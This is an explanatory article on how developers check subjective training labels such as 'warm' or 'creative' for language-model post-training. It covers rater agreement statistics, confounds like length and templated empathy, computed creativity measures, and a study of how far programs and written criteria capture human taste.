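# Verifying Training Data for Subjective Qualities Such as Emotional Tone and Creativity

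## What does it mean to verify a label such as "warm" or "creative"?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In a second stage, called post-training, developers shape how it behaves, including whether it follows instructions, which requests it refuses and what tone it takes. Before the model can learn to give better answers, a person or another program must first mark some answers as better. A label is a recorded judgement attached to a text, such as "correct", "warm", "4 out of 5 for originality" or "A is funnier than B".

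Some labels come from a verifier, a procedure that decides by a fixed rule whether an output is correct, such as an answer key for arithmetic or a unit test for code. Nobody has such a procedure for warmth, humour or creativity. To train models to have these qualities, developers use labels from people or other models, and then have to find out whether those labels can be trusted. "Verified" can refer to several checks here, and a label can pass one and fail another.

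### Where the labels enter training

In the simplest use, a developer collects texts that have the wanted quality and trains the model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote each chatbot reply in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models on the result. Such a text doesn't need a written label, because including it in the training set already amounts to claiming that it is warm. The researchers checked the trained models' outputs by computing how much more probability GPT-2, a small older model, assigns to a text after the words "The friend said" than after "The stranger said".

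Another route is to use preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, labeled to show which is better. Training on them makes the model more likely to write like the preferred response. The labeling may involve very little judging. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairs labeled by which model wrote each response, with a large model's response preferred and a much smaller model's rejected. The team added other pairs in which a GPT model scored several responses to a prompt and the worst became the rejected one.

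Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is trained on labels to score responses, or from a model judge, which is a general language model prompted to score or compare texts. Either can use a rubric, a list of written criteria that are usually weighted. The rubric in *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on rewarding good writing, gives 9 or 10 points to a response that follows every instruction and 6 to 8 to one that follows most of them.

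The Olmo developers used both verifiers and a model judge in this last stage. For mathematics, a program tidies up the model's answer, compares it with a reference answer using algebra software, and returns 1 or 0. For code, a program runs test cases. For open-ended chat, a model judge reads the response and returns a number between 0 and 1, without a reference answer. The training algorithm then uses the same formula for all these scores, whether the score is a 0.8 for a kind letter or a 1 for a correct integral.

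A mathematics verifier can be wrong too. It may fail to recognise a right answer in an unusual form, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) identifies a class of "hard-to-verify" problems where checking that two answers are equivalent itself takes reasoning. But anyone can show the mistake by redoing the algebra, whereas no such calculation can show that a judge was wrong to give a condolence letter 0.8. The same paper classes open-ended chat as "non-verifiable", and the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) makes the same division, using learned preference models for the subjective tasks. These tasks have no answer key, and programs and written criteria capture only part of a quality like warmth. But "non-verifiable" is a little too strong, because a developer can still check a label against people's judgments, provided it is clear which people were asked and what question they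 answered.

### Ten thousand condolence replies

Suppose a developer wants a model that writes decently to people who have lost a relative or friend. The developer has 10,000 condolence replies to messages from such people, each labeled warm or not warm. Some replies also come in pairs that answer the same message, with a label for which is warmer. The developer could train on the warm replies as examples, use the pairs for preference training, or train a reward model on either kind of label.

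The label "warm" could describe what the writer felt, what the text expresses, or what a reader feels. An employee at a funeral home may type a tender note out of habit while feeling very little, and the widow who receives it may find it consoling or hollow. A brother who writes "Call me. Any hour." feels a great deal of warmth but puts hardly any of it into words. "Sad" is ambiguous in the same way. A reply can come from a grieving writer, talk about grief, or make the reader cry, and any of these can happen without the others.

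Even by their own account, people fairly often feel one emotion and express another in writing. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts and asked the people who wrote them what they had felt at the event behind the post and what emotion the post expressed. The main emotion differed in about 10% of posts, ranging from 2% of posts that expressed joy to 15% of those that expressed disgust.

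A question about the reader's emotion can ask what the rater feels or what the rater thinks other readers would feel. For *EmoBank*, a collection of sentences rated for emotion, Buechel and Hahn (2017) ran separate tasks for the emotion a writer expresses and the emotion a text evokes. For evoked emotion, they asked raters about an average reader and told them to leave their own feelings aside, partly because that gave firmer grounds for excluding careless workers. This is a sensible choice, but it makes the label a guess about other people's feelings instead of a report of the rater's own. According to *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a corpus of news headlines labelled for emotion, Buechel and Hahn got better agreement between raters from the reader's perspective. A developer who picks whichever question yields the best agreement may therefore choose the reader question without deciding whether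 it is the right one.

Many datasets leave this choice open. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) point out that a sentence can name an emotion, imply a character's state or provoke a response in the reader, and that guidelines rarely specify which of these raters should label. Until someone settles this for the condolence replies, the flag is ambiguous, and statistical analysis of the finished labels can't resolve the ambiguity. The natural target for this developer is probably what the bereaved person feels, which is also the hardest to measure because most raters are not bereaved.

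A reader's response also depends on things outside the text, such as who they believe wrote it. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants judged the sender of a thank-you or an apology as less warm when a label said AI had helped, but the label made no significant difference for bragging or blaming. Participants in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) said that texts, even ones they had liked, lost their warmth once they learned AI had been involved. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports that readers rated emotional empathy higher when they believed a human had written the text, but that this belief did not affect their ratings of cognitive empathy (understanding the other person) or motivational empathy (wanting to help). An earlier study did find an effect on motivational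 empathy, so it is unsettled which kinds of empathy are affected. A condolence is closer to an apology than to a boast, so if raters saw the 10,000 replies without a byline, their flags may well be too generous for a product that tells its users they are talking to a machine.

### Four things "verified" can mean

Say the developer settles on what a bereaved reader feels. Someone who then calls the labels verified could be making any of these claims:

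1. Raters agree. Several people flagged the same replies independently and mostly gave the same answer, more often than guessing would produce.
2. The label matches the judgement of a named group, for instance hospice chaplains, or adults who lost a parent in the past year. The group needs a name because another group might answer differently.
3. The label predicts how real readers respond. Bereaved people receive the replies, and those with a "warm" flag comfort them more.
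4. The label measures warmth and not a confound, meaning some other property that tends to come along with warmth in this data, such as length.

Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, the extent to which repeated or independent judgements of the same text agree. The other claims concern validity, the extent to which a label measures the quality it names rather than something else. Labels that are mostly noise cannot be valid, so some reliability is necessary for validity, but it is far from sufficient. Reliability is much easier to report than validity because a developer can compute it from the labels alone.

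Raters can agree on a label that is wrong, as happened with the social media posts. Bagdon and his co-authors had three readers for each of 1,440 posts and asked them to work out which emotion the author had expressed. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Readers matched each other at 0.57 but matched the author at only 0.47. The gap was wider for joy, at 0.82 against 0.58. Taking the majority vote of the three readers raised the match with the author only to 0.48. The readers also described the event behind the post in terms closer to each other's than to the author's, so they seem to have shared a reading of the post that was often wrong. Adding more raters of the same kind would make such a label more stable but leave most of the error in place.

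Whether this counts as a failure, however, depends on what the label is supposed to record. If it is supposed to record what the author meant, these readers are a poor way to check it. If it is supposed to record how the post comes across to strangers, their shared reading is what the developer wants, and the author's opinion doesn't matter. Since the same numbers support one label and undermine the other, the developer has to choose between them before running the check.

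In a more extreme case of reliability without validity, a model judge gives the same verdict even when it should change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading, which is perfectly consistent and useless. They asked seven model judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Some edits, such as reordering clauses, did not affect the correct verdict. Others changed it, for example by turning "in this basin" into "in all basins", and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. With the judges set to comparable levels of steadiness, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

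These figures concern overclaiming in science and don't directly measure warmth, but the same test applies. Moving the time of the funeral from the first line of a reply to the last should not change the flag, while replacing "I keep thinking of her laugh" with "Please accept our condolences" should flip it. Which edits are harmless depends on the quality being judged. Chen and her co-authors note that a change of register is harmless when the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence, but not when the criterion is tone.

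### When the label measures something else

Length is the best-known confound. In the unfiltered Olmo preference data, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens (word fragments) longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. The team capped the difference at 100 tokens for the chat portions. Such corrections can go too far. In RewardBench, a public test set built to keep preferred responses from being longer than rejected ones, Chen and colleagues found that picking the shorter response gave the right answer on 59.7% of pairs. On MT-Bench, a set of human votes between chatbot answers, predictors that used only surface features reproduced 67.4% of the votes. A judge could therefore agree with those votes fairly often without registering quality at all. The voters may still have considered quality, since good answers may also tend to share those surface features.

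With condolences, the more likely confound is a template. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, had people rate replies to 101 Reddit posts from users seeking support. Replies from three AI models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, while replies from human writers with a psychology background averaged 3.71. Length alone can't explain the difference, since one of the models averaged 147 words per reply and the human writers averaged 234. But between 83% and 90% of the AI replies fitted a single template, which opens by restating the person's situation and validating their feelings, then offers things like advice and information. The researchers suggest that the template explains the high ratings. This is plausible, but comparing finished replies can't separate liking the template from finding the reply empathic. If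 most of the 10,000 condolence replies flagged as warm follow the same template, the developer has the same problem, because "warm" and "follows the template" describe nearly the same texts and the data can't be used to distinguish them.

Training then passes the confound on to the model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out the reason using a standard result. Let π₀ be the model before training, r the reward, and β a constant that controls how close the new model stays to the old one. The ideal outcome of training gives response y to prompt x a probability of

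π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The reward is a single number, but if the traits behind it are independent, it works like a sum of separate scores, one for each. If raters' labels rise with both warmth and formulaic phrasing, the reward has a term for each, and training increases both. The reward doesn't indicate which one the developer meant.

Bhalla and colleagues also give a sense of how much training data carries such labels. They used a large language model to classify whether the preferred response in each pair was creative writing in Dolci-DPO, the public set of 259,922 preference pairs behind Olmo 3's chat models. The classifier marked 7,997 pairs, about 3.1%. More than half of these were fiction, and 708 were poems. The researchers dropped a catch-all category of 1,637 pairs from their own experiments because samples from it contained too many false positives. Without that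 category, the share is about 2.4%.

Either figure understates how much of the data depends on taste, because tone also matters in plenty of ordinary chat that isn't creative writing. "Creative" is also a genre label here. The classifier's instructions count poems and stories of any quality, even a one-sentence ending for a story. They exclude one-line jokes and speeches for real occasions, so an inventive eulogy would not count.

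## Why can a program not check whether a text is funny, moving or original?

Here, "program" means a fixed procedure of the kind a verifier uses, which excludes language models even though they are programs too. Such a procedure can check whether a eulogy has fourteen rhyming lines, but not whether it is inventive or moved the people at the funeral.

### What the words alone leave open

The same text can affect readers differently. "She is with God now" may comfort a widow who believes it and grate on one who doesn't. A program that receives only the text has to return the same verdict for both widows, so it will be wrong about one of them. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* that creativity also depends on what the observer already knows and likes. A developer could give the program facts about the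 reader as well, but nobody has written the rule that leads from those facts to the verdict.

Whether a text is moving also depends on the occasion. "He would have complained about the sandwiches" is a lovely thing to write to a daughter who has just described how her father grumbled through every family funeral, but it would baffle anyone else. Jokes depend on context even more. For a large study of taste, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered captions from the New Yorker's cartoon contest but left them out of the main results because none of their models could see the cartoons. They also transcribed 72 Saturday Night Live sketches, half of which had aired and half of which had been cut after dress rehearsal. Neither programs nor written criteria could distinguish the aired sketches from the cut ones using the scripts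 alone. With so few scripts, the test might have missed a modest signal, but the decisions plausibly depended on the performance and the audience.

Whether a text is original depends on everything written before it. "Grief is the price we pay for love" was presumably striking the first time someone wrote it, but now it appears on sympathy cards. To judge originality, a program needs the earlier texts and a way to recognise the same idea in different words. Searching for exact wording is easy, but it would miss a paraphrase such as "Mourning is what loving someone costs."

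Finally, people can recognise some qualities without being able to state them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A funeral director may see at once that a letter is hollow but be unable to give a rule for sorting the next hundred. Even when a rule is written down, people may apply it differently. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

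### What computed measures of creativity count

Researchers do have programs that score creativity, but each one counts something that often accompanies creative writing.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model reads one token at a time and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens t₁ … t_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

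If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Researchers who use perplexity to measure creativity treat a high value as a sign of surprise. But "Please accept our deepest refrigerators" also has a high perplexity, as does a row of random letters, because perplexity doesn't measure whether the surprise has a point. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) notes that perplexity was originally a measure of fluency, for which a low value is better.

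Counts of distinct word sequences measure repetition. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the simplest version divides the number of different n-grams in a text by the total number. Long texts do badly on this because ordinary words recur. A corrected version, for single words, divides instead by the number of different words one would expect after drawing C words at random from a vocabulary of V:

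expected distinct words = V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

With a toy vocabulary of 1,000 words, a 100-word reply containing 70 different words scores 0.70 uncorrected and about 0.74 corrected. A 1,000-word letter containing 400 different words scores 0.40 uncorrected and 0.63 corrected. Shuffling the words into nonsense changes neither score, and an elegy that repeats a name on purpose scores lower for it. Replacing the second "sorry" with "regretful" raises both scores. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a paper on getting more varied creative writing out of one model, warns that such scores can rise with new wording even when there are no new ideas.

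Embedding diversity is meant to measure how much the sentences in a text differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. The program takes the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors, averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1. A reply that moves from the funeral to car insurance to a soup recipe therefore scores higher than one that stays with the dead woman throughout. The score does reflect real differences in meaning, but a writer can raise it just by changing the subject.

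The Creativity Index, which measures overlap with web text, comes closest to the ordinary idea of originality. For a given length L, the program finds the share of words in the text that do not belong to any run of L or more words that also appears in a huge reference collection. It does this for every L from 5 to 12 and adds up the eight shares, so scores run from 0 to 8. Tutone and colleagues used a collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens. "I am so sorry for your loss" certainly appears in it, yet a reply consisting only of those seven words scores 5 out of 8 by their formula, because it is too short to contain a copied run of eight words. In longer texts, a familiar thought in new wording counts as original. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* concludes that the index mostly reflects variety of vocabulary, and finds it sensitive to the choice of L and of reference collection.

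A program can also measure grammatical repetition by replacing each word with its part of speech and looking for recurring patterns. This can miss the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in AI-written empathy, because that template is a series of moves, and a writer can make each move using many different grammatical structures.

Tutone and colleagues computed measures of all these kinds for 200 short stories and found almost no correlation with people's ratings of creativity. Programs can do better at measuring narrower qualities. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 short Persian literary texts, often a single sentence each, and then built separate measures of originality, fluency and elaboration. For originality, the program measures how much a text differs from others, including others on the same topic. For fluency, by which they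 mean variety of ideas, it looks for clusters of related words, and for elaboration it measures variety of vocabulary. These simple measures matched the human ratings about as well as the strongest model judge they tried, or better, and cost much less.

This is a counter-example to the claim that computed measures are useless, but a limited one. The researchers had defined elaboration partly as richness of vocabulary, which is close to what the measure counts. They offered no measure for emotion or attractiveness. In the human ratings, originality correlated with overall creativity at only 0.58, so even a good measure of originality is at best a fair guide to overall creativity.

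### Comparing programs, written criteria and a trained model

Given enough recorded choices, researchers can measure how much of people's taste programs miss. Spangher and colleagues assembled a dataset called CreativePreferences, with 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements, from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected choices that people had already made for their own purposes, rather than asking anyone for ratings. Some are verdicts, in which a gatekeeper accepts or rejects each text. Others are expert selections, in which editors or juries pick a few texts from a pool, and the rest are crowd votes. The judgements are less varied than this list suggests, since engagement with news outlets' tweets makes up about 219 million of them and upvotes on jokes another 76 million.

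From this material they built 42 prediction tasks. One is to tell highly upvoted stories from others on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt. They compared three predictors:

- **Programs alone.** Each program computes a number from the text, and a trained model learns how to weigh the numbers.
- **Programs plus written criteria.** A language model reads each text and scores it against criteria such as "Misdirection and reveal design", answering 1, 0.5, 0 or not applicable.
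- **The full model.** This is a language model trained directly on the texts and the recorded choices. It can pick up on anything in the text, whether or not anyone has named it. The researchers trained it with and without the criterion scores and reported whichever version did better.

Of the 940 programs, all but 22 compute surface statistics such as length or readability. Only 17 certify anything outright, and those all run software tests on proposed code changes. One program for stories is supposed to detect classical plot structure, but it scores length, the number of paragraphs, and the continued use of words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" after the first third, so a long police report would score well.

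The researchers measured each predictor by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen highly upvoted story a higher score than a randomly chosen story from the other group. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1.

The verifiability gap is the AUC of programs plus written criteria minus the AUC of programs alone. It represents what people can put into words but can't check by program. The articulability gap is the AUC of the full model minus the AUC of programs plus criteria. It represents what the full model can predict but the written criteria can't. For story upvotes, the AUC is .609 for programs alone, .665 for programs plus criteria and .792 for the full model, so the verifiability gap is .056 and the articulability gap is .127.

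Since 0.5 is what guessing achieves, the researchers subtract it before working out shares. The share of the predictable signal that programs and criteria reach together is

(.665 − .5) / (.792 − .5) = .165 / .292 ≈ 57%

The same arithmetic on some of their other tasks gives a wide range.

| What people decided | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share programs reach | Share programs and criteria reach |
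|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | .609 | .665 | .792 | 37% | 57% |
| Joke upvotes | .634 | .721 | .760 | 52% | 85% |
| Citations of a research paper | .695 | .724 | .888 | 50% | 58% |
| Selection of a paper for a conference spotlight | .531 | .589 | .639 | 22% | 64% |
| Acceptance of a code change | .550 | .638 | .692 | 26% | 72% |
| Placement on a news homepage | .643 | .729 | .740 | 60% | 95% |

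Even for code, where unit tests are the model case of a verifier, programs capture only about a quarter of the signal in whether a project's maintainers accept a change. Maintainers also care about other things, such as whether the change is small enough to review. Similarly, on a mathematics forum, checks for correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept.

### How firm is the 57%?

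The share could be too low because nobody had thought of the right criteria. Spangher and colleagues searched for more in rounds, showing language models the texts for which the existing criteria had led to wrong predictions and asking for new criteria. On story upvotes, the AUC rose from .607 with 8 criteria to .665 with 144, by which point it had nearly levelled off.

To estimate what further searching would add, they adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If many of the latest catches are of new species, plenty must remain. Let μ be the fraction of the last round's proposals that nobody had proposed before, and G the AUC that the search has gained. The undiscovered criteria should then add at most about

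G · μ / (1 − μ)

For story upvotes, μ was .367 and G was .015, which gives .009. That would bring the criteria to .674, still well short of .792.

The formula assumes that a search turns up the most valuable criteria early. As a test, the researchers cut their searches off at 30 earlier points and compared the limit predicted at each point with what the search later found. The limit held at 18 of the 30 points according to the appendix table, but at all 30 according to a footnote in the main text. Most of the failures came early in a search.

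A bigger problem is that other people's search methods found criteria that the researchers' own method had missed. One of these methods, ExperiGen, reached .689 on story upvotes by itself, above the supposed limit of .674. Combining the criteria from all the methods gave .703, and using that figure in the formula raises the share within reach of criteria from 57% to about 70%. Across 13 tasks, the average share beyond the reach of criteria fell from 38% to 21% once the researchers pooled all the criteria and added their allowance for undiscovered ones. It fell to zero or nearly zero on only two tasks. So the gap seems to be real on most tasks, but a good part of it was due to missing criteria.

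The full model's score could also be too high if the model learned confounds as well as quality. To check for this, the researchers scrambled the word order of the texts, since a criterion about pacing that still works on scrambled text must be measuring length or vocabulary. They also tested whether each criterion still predicted anything among texts from the same period, venue or length band. Finally, they had a language model classify each criterion by whether it concerned the quality of the work or how the text had reached its audience or the dataset.

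They tested these checks on a fake criterion. They added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, then wrote a criterion that praised the mark as "typographic closure after the punchline". The scrambling test did not flag the criterion, but the other checks did.

For story upvotes they listed 70 spurious cues, among them choppy one-line paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. Subtracting the effect of these cues statistically brought the full model down from .79 to about .73. The calculation then becomes

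(.665 − .5) / (.73 − .5) = .165 / .23 ≈ 72%

The criteria are no better than before. Their share has grown because there is less for them to explain.

It isn't obvious which figure to believe. A longer story may also be a better one, so subtracting the effect of length removes some real quality, and .73 is probably too low. But the .665 in this calculation is uncorrected, and the criteria may rely on some of the same cues. In ten of 13 tasks, the subtraction lowered the full model's score to the criteria's score or below it. Spangher and colleagues regard those ten results as uninformative because the method overcorrects. That's a fair defence, but it leaves fiction as one of only three tasks where the gap remains after the subtraction. The gap probably exists for stories, but nobody knows its size to within fifteen percentage points.

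### Jokes, experts and crowds

Programs and criteria together reached about 85% of the signal in joke upvotes on the Reddit forum r/Jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. The strongest criteria included the quality of the misdirection and how likely people were to share the joke. Programs alone reached only about 30% of the signal on the median humour task. They reached about half on joke upvotes, but they used surface statistics, and none of them detects a punchline.

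The criteria are not necessarily a recipe for writing jokes. A judge can use "misdirection and reveal" to know what to look for, but still has to recognise a good reveal. The judge here was a language model that had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including many jokes. When the researchers gave the same criteria to a smaller model, in a separate comparison on 16,000 jokes, the AUC fell from .752 to .679. Some of that drop may have occurred because they had used the larger model as judge when searching for criteria. "Articulable" therefore means that someone can put the quality into words for a reader who already understands a good deal, which is much less than a programmer needs.

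Expert selections were easier to articulate than crowd votes. The median articulability gap was .022 for expert selections, .044 for gatekeepers' verdicts and .047 for crowd votes. This is partly because experts' picks are hard for any model to predict, which leaves less room for a gap, but expert selections were also easier to articulate when the researchers compared shares. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement, with a rank correlation of .46 across the 28 tasks that had a full model.

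When the researchers classified tasks by whether the decider was accountable, accountability did not significantly predict the gap. This doesn't clearly support one possible explanation, that editors use reasons other people will accept because they may have to defend their choices, whereas people who upvote don't have to give a reason. For the condolence replies, the gap suggests that written criteria would capture a panel of chaplains' choice of the best few replies more fully than they would capture thumbs-up clicks from thousands of users, but nobody has tested this on condolences.

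### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

The articulability gap is what the full model predicted and Spangher and colleagues' criteria did not. They say explicitly that they have not shown that it measures the amount of tacit knowledge in a judgement. They argue for this interpretation only by ruling out alternatives, and two of their own experiments on story upvotes are evidence against its simplest version.

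In one, a language model described each story in 60 words without seeing its votes or the criteria. The researchers then trained a model on the descriptions in place of the stories. With all 76,867 training examples it reached an AUC of .771, compared with .802 for a model trained on the stories themselves. Measured from the criteria's .665, the descriptions recover

(.771 − .665) / (.802 − .665) ≈ 77%

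of the gap. In a smaller trial, rewriting the descriptions as flat plot summaries with no evaluative language hardly changed the result. So most of what the criteria had missed was something that a short, plain summary could convey, such as a comic twist. What nobody had written down was the general rule for which of these things readers reward, and the model had tens of thousands of votes from which to learn it. That rule is unstated, but this is a weaker claim than saying that nobody could state it.

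The other experiment concerns timing. A predictor that used only when a story was posted and its place in the thread, and none of its words, scored .829, higher than the full model. Stories that appear early under a prompt presumably get more readers and so more votes. Adding timing to the comparison cut the gap from .097 to .037. Comparing stories with similar positions in the posting order instead shrank the gap by only about 30%, so timing doesn't account for all of it. But upvotes clearly depend on exposure as well as taste, and the full model may have learned textual signs of when a story was posted.

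Some of what the full model learns also goes out of date quickly. A version trained on jokes up to 2018 beat the criteria by only .007 on jokes from 2019 and 2020, while the version trained on all years beat them by .060. This could support the tacit reading, since some sociologists use "collective tacit knowledge" to mean shared and shifting norms, but it could equally reflect passing topics. The researchers point out that no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert's rubric might close more of the gap.

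Whatever its cause, the gap affects which texts a developer would keep. Among stories answering the same prompt, readers had favoured the full model's top-ranked story about 6 percentage points more often than the criteria's. Both predictors also ranked 22 stories written for a prompt about a necromancer. The criteria ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model ranked first a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite marks. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth, and there were no reader votes to show which was better. But the criteria did include voice, so in this case the predictors differed in how much weight they gave a named quality, which a developer can at least discuss.

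### What a program can check

Programs can still check properties of subjective data that don't require judging the quality itself. For the condolence replies, a program can confirm that a reply is under 150 words, contains no bullet points, and spells the dead person's name as the message spelled it. A reply that gets the name wrong has failed whatever its tone. The program can also find word-for-word duplicates among the 10,000 replies and search for banned phrases such as "everything happens for a reason". If the request set a constraint, such as exactly three sentences or no mention of religion, the program can count the sentences or search for words from a list of religious terms.

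Lists of banned phrases flag harmless sentences and miss bad ones. A ban on "at least" would catch the insensitive "At least he didn't suffer", but also the harmless "Please eat at least one proper meal today". A ban on "everything happens for a reason" would miss "there's a reason for all of this". Checks that can prove something about a text seldom apply to creative work. The ones Spangher and colleagues found for the r/WritingPrompts stories applied to 0.4% of the stories and predicted upvotes no better than guessing.

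Programs may be more useful for tracking confounds. A program can record the length of every condolence reply, its number of paragraphs and its share of stock phrases, in seconds and without error. The developer can then compare replies of similar length, as the researchers did with their texts. If the "warm" flag predicts what bereaved readers say across the whole set but not among replies of around 120 words, the flag was probably measuring length.

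## How far do human raters agree?

Suppose two people each label the same 100 condolence replies, calling 80 "warm" and 20 "not warm", and their labels match on 80 replies. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still match on about 68, because both would choose "warm" for .8 × .8 = 64% of the replies and "not warm" for .2 × .2 = 4%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two raters reached. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance,

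κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (.80 − .68) / (1 − .68) = .12 / .32 = .375

Perfect agreement gives 1 and random flagging gives about 0. The full counts show why these two raters do so poorly.

| | Second rater: warm | Second rater: not warm |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: warm | 70 | 10 |
| First rater: not warm | 10 | 10 |

The two raters each marked 20 replies as cold, but they agreed on only 10. If the developer removed every reply that one rater marked as cold, the other rater would disagree with half of the removals.

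Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each rater had flagged 50 replies as warm and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be .60. If each had flagged 90 and they had agreed on 80, it would be −.11, because they would never have agreed that a reply was cold. All three cases have 80% raw agreement, so a reader given only that figure could not tell them apart. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, discusses this effect of label imbalance and recommends reporting confidence intervals. With only 100 replies, the 95% interval around .375 runs from about .15 to .60, so the same raters could easily get a much higher or lower kappa on another sample of replies.

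Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is how much raters disagree about the same text, and D_e is how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all their labels across the texts. For the two raters above, alpha is .378, almost the same as kappa. But alpha works with any number of raters and allows for missing answers, which matters if 40 people share the 10,000 replies and three of them rate each reply. It can also weight disagreements by size. On a warmth scale from 1 to 5, a common choice is to square the difference, so that 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16.

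Both measures are hard to interpret when a text can have several correct labels. Kappa assumes that each text belongs in exactly one category. If one rater marks a reply as "sad" and "warm" and another marks it only as "warm", they partly agree, but the formula can't count partial agreement. Researchers therefore often treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question and report agreement for each.

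### Emotions in Reddit comments and in Hemingway

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, had people label about 58,000 Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), 82 raters took part, with three or five for each comment. At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but at least three did so on only 31%. The first measure is lenient, since two raters out of five can meet it whatever the others chose. The second is strict for comments with three raters, because all of them must share a label.

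*Emo Pillars* (2025), a paper on training emotion classifiers, calls the agreement in this dataset "rather low". It also cites an analysis by Yang and colleagues (2023), who found that more of the labels fit a comment without its context. Half of the comments are 12 tokens or shorter, so raters probably disagreed partly because they had to guess what the writer was replying to. The same would happen with the condolence replies if raters saw "He would have complained about the sandwiches" without the daughter's message about her father.

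More context doesn't guarantee agreement. For *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants label Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, split into 1,677 units of roughly a sentence each. The assistants read the whole book, then went through it again in order and gave each unit up to three of eight emotions. They could also choose "no emotion" or write in other emotions. All three were native English speakers, women in their mid-twenties and members of the same research group. Alpha still ranged from .09 for trust to .28 for sadness, which would make the labels unusable by conventional guidelines.

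Ohman and Koufakou printed these figures to show how poorly such measures suit emotion labels, and their criticism is reasonable. The two assistants who labeled most of the book chose the same first emotion for only 42% of the units but had at least one emotion in common for 62%, and the order in which they entered emotions did not indicate importance. In one unit, an assistant chose anticipation and fear while another left the main field empty and wrote in "pessimism". An agreement statistic counts these as unrelated answers, though pessimism is arguably a mix of anticipation and fear.

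But the 62% overstates how far the raters agreed, because two raters who each picked two of the eight emotions at random would have at least one in common 46% of the time. Each alpha measures agreement about a single emotion, for example whether a sentence expresses trust. A value of .09 means that one assistant's answer was a very poor guide to another's. A developer couldn't safely use these labels to build a dataset of trusting sentences.

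### What lies behind a low score

A low alpha shows that raters disagreed, but not why. Öhman and colleagues looked for reasons in individual raters' answers from the Hemingway labels, GoEmotions and *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts in 28 languages labeled for emotion by fluent speakers. They used the English part of *BRIGHTER*, in which 5 to 30 people rated each of 5,655 texts from 0 to 3 on six emotions.

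Raters disagree partly because the categories overlap. To find overlaps, the researchers calculated lift. If a rater marks disgust in 10% of all sentences but in 24% of those that another rater marked as angry, the lift is 2.4. In the Hemingway data, the lift for disgust and anger was 2.41, so many apparent disagreements were between two names for the same hostile passage. When one rater chose fear, the other chose anticipation 1.52 times as often as usual, but each rater chose the two emotions together less often than chance would predict. The raters seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternative readings of a passage rather than as a blend.

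In the BRIGHTER data, the largest lift (2.50) was between happiness and "social warmth", which individual raters often marked together. This is a minor concern for the condolence project, because a warm condolence is rarely happy. Raters who are used to finding warmth in cheerful messages may overlook it in a sad one.

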